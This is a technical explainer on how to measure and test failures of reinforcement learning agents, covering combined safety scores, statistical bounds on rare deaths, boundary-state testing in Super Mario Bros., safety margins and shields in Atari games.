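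The weights in a score can also differ from those in the reward used to train an agent. In Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky's training reward, an agent loses 2.5 points for hitting a child and 1.5 for hitting an adult, a ratio of 1.7, compared with 4 in the weighted score. Reaching the goal earns at least 3 points in training, so a collision with a child cancels less than one success there but four in the score. Xu and colleagues likewise used the city to train an agent, with the same 10-point penalty for each traffic violation and for each collision that happened while the robot was moving. Such differences can be justified, because a very large penalty can stop an agent from learning to move at all. But an agent that does poorly on the score may have learned exactly the trade-off set by its training reward.

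### Multiplying by a penalty

On the public leaderboard of the driving simulator CARLA, an agent's driving score for a route is the share of the route it completes multiplied by a penalty for its infractions. In the version that researchers used for years, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the score by 0.50, with another vehicle by 0.60 and with a fixed object by 0.65. A car that finished the route but hit one pedestrian and one vehicle would score 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30.

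If each death in the platform game halves the value of a success, A gets (30 + 15 + 7.5)/100 = 0.525 and B gets 0.75. These results are close to those under Success Weighted by Collision. The two formulas differ here only for successes with two deaths, which count as a quarter of a success instead of a third.

Over a long route, multiplying the score by a penalty for each collision can reward an agent for stopping early. Suppose a car would hit a pedestrian one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the route. The table compares halving the score for each collision with dividing it by one plus the number of collisions.

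| The car stops | Share of route | Collisions | Score with halving | Score with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the first pedestrian | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Just before the second | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Just before the third | 0.75 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| At the finish | 1.00 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

With halving, the car doubles its score by parking halfway. The higher score is in one sense deserved, because the car hits two fewer people. But a developer could get it by programming the car to stop after a certain distance, without improving how it drives. With division, stopping early makes no difference in this example. Neither version gives a higher score to the car that stops before hitting anyone than to the one that hits a pedestrian and continues to the halfway point.

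Multiplication also makes the penalty for a collision depend on what the agent has done before. On a completed route, hitting the first pedestrian removes half the maximum score, and hitting the tenth removes less than a thousandth of it. Further collisions therefore barely lower the score of an agent that has already done badly, whereas a weighted sum with a fixed w penalizes the tenth collision as much as the first.

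### Achievement per death

Players of shooting games have long compared themselves by their kill-to-death ratio, the number of kills divided by the number of deaths. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) used this ratio to evaluate an agent that played Doom from the screen image. The official score in its matches was kills minus suicides, so being killed by an opponent lowered the agent's ratio but not its score.

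Against the game's built-in opponents, human players averaged 12.6 kills and 8.3 deaths, a kill-to-death ratio of 1.52. The agent averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths, a ratio of 5.52, although the paper prints 5.12. When the agent and humans played against each other, the agent's ratio fell to 1.33 and the humans' to 0.49. The ratio therefore depends on the opponents, so ratios from different line-ups are not comparable.

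Lample and Chaplot worried about "camper" behaviour, in which a player stays in one part of the map and waits for enemies. Their agent did this when they trained one network to play the whole game, so they used one network for fighting and another for exploring the map. The exploration network took over whenever no enemy was in sight or the agent had run out of ammunition.

On a map the agent knew from training, it made 138 kills with the exploring network and 167 without it. Its kill-to-death ratio was better with the network, at 5.52 against 4.64, which corresponds to 25 deaths instead of 36. Kills minus deaths, however, was better without the network, at 131 against 113. That order reverses only if each death counts as more than about 2.6 kills. The result is ten years old and is weak evidence of how well current agents play, but the same conflict can arise with any ratio.

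A player can also get a high kill-to-death ratio by camping. A player who hides all game and gets 5 kills for 1 death has a ratio of 5.0, while a player with 50 kills and 11 deaths has a ratio of about 4.5. Reports of the ratio should therefore include the number of kills or the amount of exploration.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*, apply the idea to Minecraft, where agents based on language models explore for 30 game days and share what they learn. Minecraft gives experience points (XP) for activities such as mining and fighting, and the measure is the average for each life:

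XP per life = XP / (deaths + 1)

Points per life is the agent's score divided by its number of deaths plus 1. The added 1 counts the life the agent is still living when the game stops, and it keeps the formula defined for an agent that never dies. An agent with 300 points and two deaths gets 100 points per life, and one with 120 points and no deaths gets 120.

Adding 1 to the number of deaths makes the result depend on how long the test lasts. If an agent never dies, doubling the number of days roughly doubles its XP per life, because all the points still count toward one life. If it dies every few days, its result barely changes. The rules also protected each agent's belongings after death, so dying set these agents back less than it does most Minecraft players.

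As with death rates, the result also depends on whether the evaluator pools the episodes before dividing. With flags counted instead of XP and all 100 episodes pooled, A gets 90/121 = 0.74, B gets 80/11 = 7.3 and C gets 0/1 = 0. Dividing within each episode and then averaging gives Success Weighted by Collision again, with scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0. B's score is therefore about ten times A's with pooling, but only about a third higher with averaging. An agent with one clean success and 99 idle episodes gets 1 with pooling, which puts it ahead of A, but only 0.01 with averaging.

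Yuan and colleagues also list deaths in a separate column, and they count how many of an agent's deaths repeat an earlier one, which none of the combined formulas includes. If one agent dies from five different causes and another falls into lava five times, their death counts are equal, but only the first agent shows any sign of learning from its mistakes.

### One score or several figures

All these formulas rank B above A, except the weighted sum with a very small w. They agree partly because B gives up only a little success for far fewer deaths. With a closer trade-off they can easily disagree, because each formula weighs deaths against success differently, even if it has no visible weights. In a successful episode, the safe success rate deducts a whole success for the first death and nothing for the second. Success Weighted by Collision deducts a half and then a sixth, and the halving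 rule deducts a half and then a quarter.

One argument for a single score is that someone eventually has to choose between agents. A public leaderboard has to rank them, and a training run produces many versions of an agent, while researchers can usually test only a few. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, for instance, used the weighted score on separate validation episodes to decide which version of each method to test, so the weights influenced the results before the final comparison began. Someone who picks an agent from separate columns for success and deaths also trades one against the other, but at an unstated rate, which is harder to criticise than a published weight.

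The objection to a single score is that enough success can make up for any amount of harm, at a rate few readers will work out. Readers also can't tell from the score whether success or safety has changed. An agent whose score rises from 0.60 to 0.65 may have become safer, or more successful and less safe, as in the test with robot measurements.

Reporting success and failures separately avoids this but can make it impossible to rank the agents. Agent A has the highest success rate, C has the fewest deaths, and B is in the middle on both, so no agent beats another on both measures. Sometimes the choice is still easy. When Eftekhar and colleagues added a small collision penalty to their training reward, the success rate fell from 67.62% to 66.33%, while the share of episodes without a collision rose from 46.90% to 60.57%. Most people would probably choose the policy trained with the penalty,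 but that is a judgement the figures alone can't justify.

A fixed limit on failures settles some of these cases. The evaluator rejects every agent above the limit and ranks the rest by success. With a limit of 0.1 deaths per episode, A is rejected and B ranks first. With a limit of 0.05, B is rejected too, and agent C, which does nothing, ranks first. If every agent is above the limit, there is no ranking. For example, a limit of one collision per episode would reject all eight models in the simulated city, including those that collided a third as often as the worst. A limit can also separate two agents whose failure rates are almost equal, passing one and rejecting the other. Choosing a limit is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight, but people may find it easier to discuss how many deaths are acceptable than how many successes a death is worth.

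A compromise for weighted sums is to report the range of weights over which each agent leads, so that readers can apply their own weight for a death. In the platform game, B leads if a death counts as anything between 1/11 of a success and 8 successes. That range is so wide that few readers would have reason to disagree with the ranking.

Xu and colleagues report no such check for the factor of 10 in their safety score, but their tables allow a rough one. At the most crowded level, the models averaged 40.7 collisions and 0.18 traffic violations per episode, so violations add only 1.8 to the penalty even after being multiplied by 10. Claude Fable 5.1 scores better than Claude Sonnet 5 on that level, and the factor would have to rise to about 40 to reverse their order. The most arbitrary-looking weight in the formula therefore has little influence on this comparison. The score mostly reflects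 the number of collisions, so for these models a plain collision count would have been nearly as informative and easier to understand.

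## Measuring rare failures and testing agents close to danger

Good agents die rarely, so a test of 30 or 100 episodes may contain no deaths, giving a measured death rate of zero even if the agent was just lucky. An evaluator can calculate how high the true rate could be and run more episodes if the answer is too high. Another option, which requires less testing, is to place the agent in dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

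### Upper bounds from clean records

Suppose an agent dies in a share p of its episodes, and what happens in one episode doesn't affect the next. The chance of n episodes in a row without a death is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Episodes played, all without a death | 95% upper bound on the share of fatal episodes |
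|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Thirty episodes without a death are therefore still consistent with a death in almost one episode in ten. Thirty is a realistic number, since Giacobbe and colleagues tested their Atari agents from 30 starting states. The Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games, so it would have a 69% chance of playing 30 games without attempting one.

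One fatal episode raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who sees one needs about 4,740 episodes, instead of 2,995, to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Comparing two agents is harder still. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in each episode, another has a 2 in 1,000 chance, and an evaluator runs 1,000 episodes with each. In about 39% of such comparisons, the more dangerous agent will die no more often than the safer one.

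All these figures assume independent episodes. If a game has no random events and the agent always picks its highest-rated action, every episode from the same starting state is identical, so 3,000 of them provide no more information than one.

### Episodes and training runs

An upper bound from 2,995 episodes applies only to the policy that played them. If researchers train the same algorithm again from a different random seed, the new policy may die far more often.

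For example, suppose a researcher trains an agent five times and tests each policy for 100 episodes. Three policies never die, one dies in a single episode, and the fifth dies in 40. Pooling the 500 episodes gives a death rate of 8.2%, with a standard 95% interval of 5.8% to 10.6%. None of the five policies has a death rate in that range. The interval is too narrow because it treats all 500 episodes as independent, even though 40 of the 41 deaths came from one training run.

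The bootstrap works better here. The researcher draws five runs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, averages their death rates, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages fall between 0% and about 24%. This range is still rough because there are only five runs. Even if all five policies had been safe, the true share of bad training runs could still be as high as 45%, by the same formula as for clean episodes.

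Someone who wants to use a particular policy needs an uncertainty interval computed over that policy's episodes, but showing that one algorithm is safer than another requires an interval computed over training runs.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Chan, Fishman and colleagues measure both kinds of variation separately, along with how much performance fluctuates within a training run. For simulated robots, they trained each algorithm 30 times on each task and ran each final policy 30 times. For Atari, they had only five training runs per game.

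### Tail measures

Chan and colleagues also measure how bad the worst results are, using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. It is the average of the worst few per cent of results:

CVaR(X) = average of X over the results with X ≤ q

X is the score, and q is the value below which a chosen share of the results, such as 5%, lies. The two agents both average 990 points over 100 episodes, but the first scores 990 every time, while the second scores 1,000 in 99 episodes and 0 in one. The worst five episodes average 990 for the first agent and 800 for the second.

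CVaR computed from scores misses deaths that don't lower the score, so for safety it is better to compute it from deaths, by averaging the number of deaths over the episodes with the most. In the platform game, the worst ten of each agent's 100 episodes average three deaths for agent A and one for agent B.

Chan and colleagues compared DQN and three of its successors on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, in some cases by a statistically significant margin. The study measured scores rather than deaths. It ranked the algorithms within each game and averaged the ranks, so its summary doesn't show how bad the worst results were.

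Some recent Atari papers report the interquartile mean, which does the opposite of CVaR. It discards the worst quarter of the results, where a rare disaster is likely to be.

CVaR still needs a large sample, because the worst 1% of 100 episodes is a single episode. If an agent dies in one episode in 1,000, deaths make up only a fiftieth of the worst 5% of episodes, so their effect on the average for that group may be small.

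### Searching for boundary states

An agent tested on 2,995 full episodes of a platform game spends most of the test in safe parts of the level. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) instead find the dangerous situations in a level of Super Mario Bros. and start the agent in them.

Their method first uses a depth-first search to look for a route to the goal. The search tries one action after another until Mario reaches the goal or dies. After a death, it returns to the most recent state that still has an untried action. For example, if Mario runs into a pit, the search backs up a step and tries a jump. If that jump comes too late, it backs up further until it finds a point from which a jump clears the pit.

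Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if the agent is certain to die from there whatever policy it follows. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action from it can lead to a bad state. The last point from which Mario can still clear the pit is a boundary state, because one more step forward makes the fall unavoidable. The tests use the boundary states to which the search had to backtrack on its way to the goal.

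Since a game may respond differently to the same action, the search repeats each action several times. The number of repetitions is

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the rarest outcome and c is the desired chance of seeing it. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, that is 22 repetitions. This is the same calculation as for clean records. With p = 0.001 and c = 0.95, it gives 2,995.

The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster. But the search finds only the boundary states along one route, and a level may have many others.

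### The three sets of tests

In the simplest set of tests, a program replays the recorded actions until Mario is in a boundary state. The agent then takes over for 40 steps and fails if Mario dies during them. Tappler and colleagues ran each test 10 times and measured the share of runs that failed.

A second set of tests also starts the agent slightly before and after each boundary state. With an interval of two steps, this gives five tests per boundary state. Every test starts on the recorded route, so the agent never starts in a position that is already lost.

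The third set tests what happens after other actions near the boundary. The program stops k steps before the boundary state, forces the agent through every possible sequence of k actions, and lets it play on after each one. With five actions and k = 2, there are 25 sequences per boundary state. Tappler and colleagues treat a test as invalid if the forced actions consistently end the episode. That rule doesn't exclude a sequence that leaves Mario alive but certain to die a few steps later, so the agent may have been unable to avoid some of the failures in this set.

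### Results in Super Mario Bros.

The researchers trained three agents with a variant of DQN. They differed in the actions available to them:

- The two-move agent could only run fast to the right and jump to the right.
- The basic agent could also run slowly to the right or left.
- The right-complex agent could not run left, but it could press up and down as well, which gave it the largest set of actions.

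The search used only the two moves that all three agents had, so each agent could in principle have followed the recorded route to the goal.

After 80,000 training episodes, the right-complex agent died in about 38% of the simplest tests and the two-move agent in 10%. Every agent died at least once in each of the three sets of tests. The right-complex agent had the fewest deaths in the early boundary states, probably because it had practised them most. Starting it slightly before or after the boundary exposed failures that the simplest tests had missed.

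Ten repetitions of a test can miss a rare failure, since an agent that dies 10% of the time at some boundary state has a 35% chance of surviving all ten. This happened in a further experiment, where the simplest tests found deaths at one boundary state but a larger set that included the same test found none.

The agents lost 25 points for dying, five times the most they could earn in one step. Tappler and colleagues suggest that this penalty may still have been too small to make the right-complex agent careful. Their suggestion is plausible because the discount factor of 0.9 reduces the penalty for a death 20 steps away to about 3 points.

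They also checked whether safer agents earned more reward. After 20,000 training episodes, the safest agent was the basic one, which earned the least, but after 80,000 it was the two-move agent, which earned the most. Across all agents, four stages of training and all sets of tests, the correlation between the share of failures and the average reward was −0.7. High reward often went with few deaths, but the correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Part of the correlation arises because every death subtracts 25 points and ends the chance to earn more.

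In another experiment, the agents earned points only for completing a section of the level, defeating an enemy or picking up a power-up. The penalty for dying remained 25 points, so it was larger relative to the rewards. Tappler and colleagues expected this to make the agents safer, but after 20,000 episodes the failure rates were higher in all but one comparison. They think these agents may have learned less, since they also played worse overall.

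Agents trained on the second level, 1-2, did considerably worse in the safety tests. This level has more boundary states, and the two-move agent failed almost every time at several of them, although it was again the safest agent and earned the most reward. The agents' ranking was more stable between levels than their failure rates, so an algorithm's failure rate on one level is a poor guide to how safe it will be on another.

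Separate tests measured reward from unfamiliar positions. Tappler and colleagues evolved new action sequences from the recorded route, favouring those that earned reward and visited new states. They let each agent take over partway through a sequence and compared its reward with what the rest of the sequence would have earned. On the first level, no agent came close to this benchmark after 20,000 episodes. After 80,000, only the two-move agent beat it from starting points early in the level. On level 1-2, the agents matched it only when they took over near the end.

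### States the agent may never reach

A common objection to such tests is that a program chose the starting states, and the agent might never reach them. For example, an agent that always jumps well before a pit never stands at its edge. The 38% is also not a death rate for ordinary play, because it depends on which situations the program selected and weights them equally.

An agent that can't cope with a nearby state is safe only as long as it never reaches that state, and a slightly different start or an enemy in a new place could lead it there. Tappler and colleagues hold that a safe agent should avoid violations in any situation it faces.

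Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this reply in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. They trained two DQN agents to cross a small grid without slipping into lava. One always started from the same state and the other from random states. The grid has 196 states, each a combination of position and direction. In tests, the first agent's policy was unsafe in 51 of them, including some where any policy would be unsafe. The second agent's policy was safe in every state where safety was possible.

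Failures in states near the agent's usual route are a more serious warning in a game with changing levels or random enemies. If the level never changes and has no random events, an agent that always follows one safe route is safe there. An evaluator can also record how often the agent reaches each dangerous state in ordinary play. If it enters a state in 1 of 100 episodes and dies there 38% of the time, that state accounts for about 4 fatal episodes in 1,000.

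An agent that passes such tests may still be unsafe in situations they didn't cover. Pranger and colleagues point out that when tests designed to find failures find none, they provide no assurance that the agent is safe, because they don't measure how much of the game they have covered. Their own method can provide that assurance, but it needs a model of the game with the probability of every outcome.

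For each state, the program calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe, over all the choices the policy might make in states not yet tested. If even the lowest probability meets the safety requirement, the state is safe regardless of those choices. The program then ranks the remaining states by how much the choice of action matters:

importance = (safety after the best action) − (safety after the worst action)

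An action's "safety" here is the highest probability of staying safe achievable after it. The program checks which actions the policy takes in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions in those states from the model and recalculates. In the lava grid, checking the first policy in 33 states was enough to classify all 196 states.

The Atari game Skiing has about 2.2 million states, even in a model that includes only the skier's position, angle and speed. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranking states and tested a fifth of each group, which reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. The agent collided only when it started too close to an obstacle. Testing only part of each group can miss unsafe behaviour, so this version no longer provides the full guarantee.

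### Reusable tests and more realistic starts

Search-based testing has since become an established method. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool for reinforcement learning, lists it among the common ways to test policies. Two recent studies deal with states that no agent could survive and states that would never occur in normal play.

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) generated test states for four simplified Atari games by changing details of existing states. An agent failed a test if its episode ended within ten steps. To exclude states where death was unavoidable, they kept only those that at least one of 15 well-trained policies survived, and they preferred states in which many of the other policies died.

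They could confirm that between about 40% and 90% of the candidates were survivable, depending on the game and how the states were generated. They suspect that many of the rest were not. Counting deaths in those states would have made the agents seem more dangerous than they were. The filter can also reject survivable states, because a better sixteenth policy might survive a state in which the first 15 failed.

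The study also shows how much failures depend on the individual agent. The researchers used a program to find states in which the best policy failed, then tested 20 other policies of similar strength in those states. On average, the other policies failed in 23.5% of the states in Breakout and 87.7% in Space Invaders. Most of the Breakout failures were therefore specific to one training run, while Space Invaders had situations that nearly every policy handled badly. Tests built around one agent's failures would rank it unfairly against others, a problem that a shared set like Betten and colleagues' avoids.

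Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, test an agent by changing only the starting configuration of an episode and letting the agent play without interference. For Super Mario, a harder configuration would have more enemies and pits. They argue that the usual practice of looking for failures where reward is low works badly for well-trained agents. In CartPole, for example, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which ones came close to failure.

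Their method, Prior Random Testing, starts with the values that should make the task hardest, then places further tests in the largest gaps between tested values. Suppose a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test uses 1, which is 0.3 away from its nearest neighbour, and the following test uses 0.5, which is 0.2 away. Filling the gaps matters because agents sometimes fail at an easy task after succeeding at a hard one. Lin and colleagues report that the method took less than half the effort of random testing.

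Testing from starting configurations avoids artificial mid-game positions, but it makes dangers late in a level hard to test because the agent must first survive long enough to reach them. The share of failed tests also does not estimate the ordinary death rate, because the method deliberately favours difficult settings.

### Safety margins as a warning signal

Boundary tests take place before anyone relies on the agent, while a safety margin is a warning signal for use during play. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with Pong. Two agents can have the same score even though one keeps the ball near the middle of its paddle and the other keeps it near the edge. If they make a mistake, the second is more likely to lose the point.

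A longer paper by Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, defines the criticality of a moment t as the reward an agent would lose by acting at random for n steps:

criticality(t, n) = (expected return under the policy) − (expected return if the next n actions are random)

The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this loss stays within a chosen tolerance. Calculating it exactly means simulating the future many times, which is too slow during play, so the researchers estimate it from the gap between the ratings the agent's network gives the best and worst actions. From 1,000 episodes, they built a table that converts this gap into a margin, with bounds on the loss that should hold 95% of the time. On separate data, the bounds held in 93% to 100% of cases.

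They tested the margins on two agents in the Atari shooting game Beamrider, over 100 episodes. The table shows the average margin, measured in random actions, for a tolerated loss of 1 unit of discounted reward.

| | A3C | Ape-X |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all steps | 9.20 | 4.72 |
| Four steps before death | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Two steps before death | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| One step before death | 2.48 | 2.00 |

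Four steps before death, A3C's margin was already far below its average, while Ape-X's was still close to normal and dropped only in the last two steps.

For A3C, 47% of deaths came immediately after one of the 5% of steps with the largest gaps, which correspond to the smallest margins. For Ape-X, 22% did. If these steps were chosen at random, about 5% of deaths would follow one, so the size of the gap does help predict deaths. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising only 5% of A3C's decisions could prevent about half of its losses.

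That conclusion is optimistic. The figures describe the last step before death, when it may be too late to save the agent. If the agent acts every four frames, one step lasts a fifteenth of a second, too short for a person to react. Most warnings would also be false alarms. Flagging 5% of the 4,500 decisions in a five-minute game means 225 warnings, or about one every 1.3 seconds. The signal is more practical for reviewing recorded games, where a person has time to examine the flagged moments.

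Margins also work poorly when the agent is about to make a fatal mistake. If its own next action will kill it, random actions can hardly make things worse, so the true criticality is low. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the substitute to detect the danger, because they expect the agent's network to have learned from similar situations that the choice of action matters. If the danger is unlike anything in training, the network may rate all actions about equally, and the agent can die without a warning.

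## What failure metrics show about agents trained only for reward

Failure metrics can show how often agents that learn from reward alone fail, and whether higher scores go with fewer failures. The 43 Atari safety properties described earlier come from a 2021 study that tested seven such agents. Later studies cover newer games, and in several of them the reward includes a penalty for dying.

### Seven Atari agents and 43 properties

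Giacobbe and Kroening ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each placed in the top five. They kept only those with pretrained agents available, so that mistakes in their own training could not affect the results. This left Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow, and they added the older DQN for comparison. Some algorithms, including DQN, came in two implementations, so they tested seven agents in all, on 30 or 31 games (the paper gives both numbers).

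Each agent played each game from 30 starting states, which differed in how long the game ran before the agent took over. After that, neither the game nor the agent behaved randomly, so each starting state led to exactly one run. The researchers followed every run until it ended or reached five minutes of play, and checked whether it contained an unsafe state. Their results therefore cover everything that could happen from those 30 starting states, but not from other starting states or in versions of the games that randomly repeat some of the agent's actions.

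The measure counts any run that reaches the time limit without an unsafe state as safe, whether the agent played well or stood in a corner.

Testing seven agents on 43 properties gives 301 agent-property pairs. In 72 of these pairs (24%), all 30 runs were safe. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties in at least one run, and all seven fully satisfied four others. Three of those four are minimal properties, which an agent can hardly score without satisfying. Results differed between agents on the remaining 15 properties, where all runs were safe in 44 of 105 pairs (42%).

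IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no agent reached 50%. IQN's lead is consistent with its good results in the reliability study by Chan and colleagues.

Properties that seem hard to people were not always hard for the agents to satisfy. Some agents satisfied properties that forbid losing a life, yet all seven let the gun overheat in Assault, which is a shallow failure.

The two implementations of DQN also differed in safety. Giacobbe and Kroening take this as evidence that safety depends on "contingent, opaque and poorly understood factors". But the 301 pairs can include only one trained agent per implementation and game, so the random seed used in training could also explain the difference.

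### Whether the agents were safe most of the time

The paper's own counts do not support its conclusion that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time" and that violations are relatively rare. For most pairs of agent and property, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. In the follow-up experiment, DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and even IQN, the safest agent, violated 21 in every run.

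The study counts whole runs, and most of them included a violation. The claim may still be true if violations are counted by frame, since an agent that loses three lives in a game is alive for nearly all of it.

Giacobbe and Kroening interpret the lack of intermediate results as a sign that the properties are insensitive to small differences in the start. The length of the runs may be another reason. If a run has 4,500 decisions and the hazard is constant, the share of runs without a death depends on the death rate as follows:

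| Average decisions per death | Runs without a death |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 11% |
| 6,500 | 50% |
| 43,000 | 90% |
| 450,000 | 99% |

Only agents in a fairly narrow range, between about 2,000 and 43,000 decisions per death, complete between 10% and 90% of their runs safely. An agent that dies every 100 decisions and one that dies every 1,000 both have almost no safe runs, so a result of 0% doesn't mean an agent is helpless. In individual runs, the researchers often saw agents handle complicated and risky situations correctly but fail in simple ones.

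The researchers also recorded how many steps each run took to reach its first unsafe state. This would be a useful addition to the share of safe runs because it can distinguish between two agents that both have 0% safe runs.

The overall percentage also depends on which properties the researchers chose. If they had added ten easy properties that every agent satisfied, the share of satisfied pairs would have risen from 24% to 38%, but the agents and their ranking would have been the same. The study is therefore better evidence for comparing the agents' safety than for estimating how safe any of them was.

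### The shield and the value of avoiding failures

In the Atari study, agents' safety had a correlation of 0.69 with their reward, so reward accounts for about half of the variation in safety. Part of this correlation arises because several of the safety properties depend on the score.

To reduce the violations, Giacobbe and Kroening added a shield to DQN and IQN. A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions before they reach the game and replaces dangerous ones. This one uses the emulator to play up to five steps ahead. It first tries the actions the agent would choose. If they lead to an unsafe state, it goes back and tries others, then picks the action the agent rates highest among those that allow five safe steps. If there is no such action, the shield lets the agent's original choice through.

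With the shield, which looked three steps ahead, both agents satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 runs without further training. The shield also fixed some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But DQN still never satisfied the 26 properties it had always violated without the shield, and IQN still never satisfied the 21 it had always violated.

The shield can't prevent a failure that becomes unavoidable more than five steps before it happens, such as a complete miss in Bowling. Looking much further ahead would take too much computation.

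The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward on average. Giacobbe and Kroening suggest that training for reward doesn't remove the violations because an agent gains little by avoiding them. This explanation is plausible for the violations that the shield prevented, but weaker for the 26 properties on which the shield made no difference, because the experiment doesn't show how much reward DQN would gain by satisfying them. In a game that ends when the lives run out, an agent that never died could earn much more reward.

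The researchers also mention insufficient training as a possible cause. Longer training could fix violations only if they reduce the agent's reward.

The method works on Atari because an emulator can save a game and replay it exactly, whereas a robot can't undo an action.

### Familiar dangers on new levels

Each Atari agent in that study played the games it had trained on. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) instead tested whether agents avoid a familiar danger on levels they have never seen.

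Their simpler game uses a 5 × 5 grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering the lava. Either event ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps with a reward of 0. The researchers report the share of new levels the agent solves and the share that end in lava, which they call catastrophes. The remaining levels are time-outs, which they consider acceptable failures. This study therefore does separate deaths from time-outs. The share of levels solved would not be enough to do this, since an agent that solves 80% of levels could have a catastrophe rate anywhere from 0% to 20%.

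Kenton and colleagues trained a DQN agent until it stopped improving on its training levels, then tested it on new ones. Even with 1,000 training levels, the agent walked into lava. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended up in the lava instead of running out of time, although a time-out carried no penalty. They report the percentages only in graphs, as averages over nine training runs.

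Agents that saw the whole map solved more new levels than agents that saw only the squares around them, but their catastrophe rate was about the same. Someone who measured only the success rate might have concluded that seeing the whole map made agents safer.

Two changes to DQN reduced catastrophes in the grid. The first averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks, since a dangerous error in one network often doesn't appear in the others. The second added a blocker like the one used in Pong, but it learned from the agent's own catastrophes in training rather than from a person's decisions. With more than 100 training levels, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new levels than plain DQN. The researchers suspect that the blocker also rejected safe moves.

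They then trained PPO on a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. The agent has to reach a coin, and the only danger is lava. The researchers trained five agents for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels). Perfect play on a small set of training levels again did not guarantee safety on new ones. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or averaging, did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

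Kenton and colleagues think CoinRun is harder than the gridworld because the danger is delayed. In the gridworld, the agent enters the lava one step after choosing the wrong direction. In CoinRun, it jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, when it is too late to avoid it.

The rewards may be another reason. In CoinRun, the agent lost 5 points whether it fell into lava or ran out of time after 1,000 steps. The total reward therefore gave it no reason to prefer running out of time, although the evaluation treated that as acceptable and falling into lava as a catastrophe. On the grid, the reward did distinguish between the two outcomes.

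The researchers also tested whether the five agents could warn of a catastrophe. Each agent's network estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the warning signal combines the average of the five estimates, μ, with their spread, σ:

U = αμ + βσ

The weights α and β determine how much each part counts. A large spread means the agents disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar situation. Including the spread improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on 10 levels, but it helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. This limits its practical value, because one step before a catastrophe in CoinRun the agent is usually already in the air.

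### Super Mario Bros. with similar returns but different failure rates

A more recent comparison shows that the return can reveal little about failures. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) rebuilt the first level as a grid of tiles and trained four algorithms, with five training runs of 10,000 episodes each. Besides DQN, they used three older methods that store a value for each pair of state and action in a table. Q-learning and SARSA update the table after every step. Monte Carlo updates it after the episode ends, using the return the agent received.

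The agent gets 100 points for reaching the flag, loses 50 for dying, gains 0.5 for each step to the right and loses 0.1 for each step it stands still. The level has three versions. The first has only terrain, such as pipes and gaps. The second adds blocks, which are worth 1 or 3 points when hit, and the third adds 17 enemies worth 5 points each. The versions therefore differ in both the game and the rewards.

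| | Win rate, terrain only (%) | Win rate, with blocks (%) | Win rate, with blocks and enemies (%) | Average return, with blocks and enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.6 | 93.4 | 76.4 | 159.4 |
| Q-learning | 98.8 | 98.9 | 86.5 | 173.3 |
| SARSA | 100.0 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 167.2 |
| Monte Carlo | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 173.9 |

On the level with enemies, Monte Carlo and Q-learning have almost the same average return, but Q-learning fails to reach the flag in 13.5% of episodes, compared with 5.1% for Monte Carlo.

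A death ends the episode, so every win here is also a clean success. Ponnock and Ho do not report deaths and time-outs separately, but if every failed episode ended in a death, DQN died in 89.4%, 6.6% and 23.6% of episodes on the three versions.

The returns provide some evidence that most failures on the first version were deaths. A win there is worth about 194 points and DQN averaged 13.0, so its failed episodes must have averaged about −8.5. An agent that moved 83 steps to the right and then died would score 83 × 0.5 − 50 = −8.5.

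Ponnock and Ho attribute DQN's poor result on the first version to the store of 50,000 past steps it trains on, which fills with failed episodes early in training. The blocks on the second version provide small rewards throughout the level, so the store contains more to learn from. The rewards on the first version can't be the whole explanation, because the other three algorithms received the same rewards and nearly always won.

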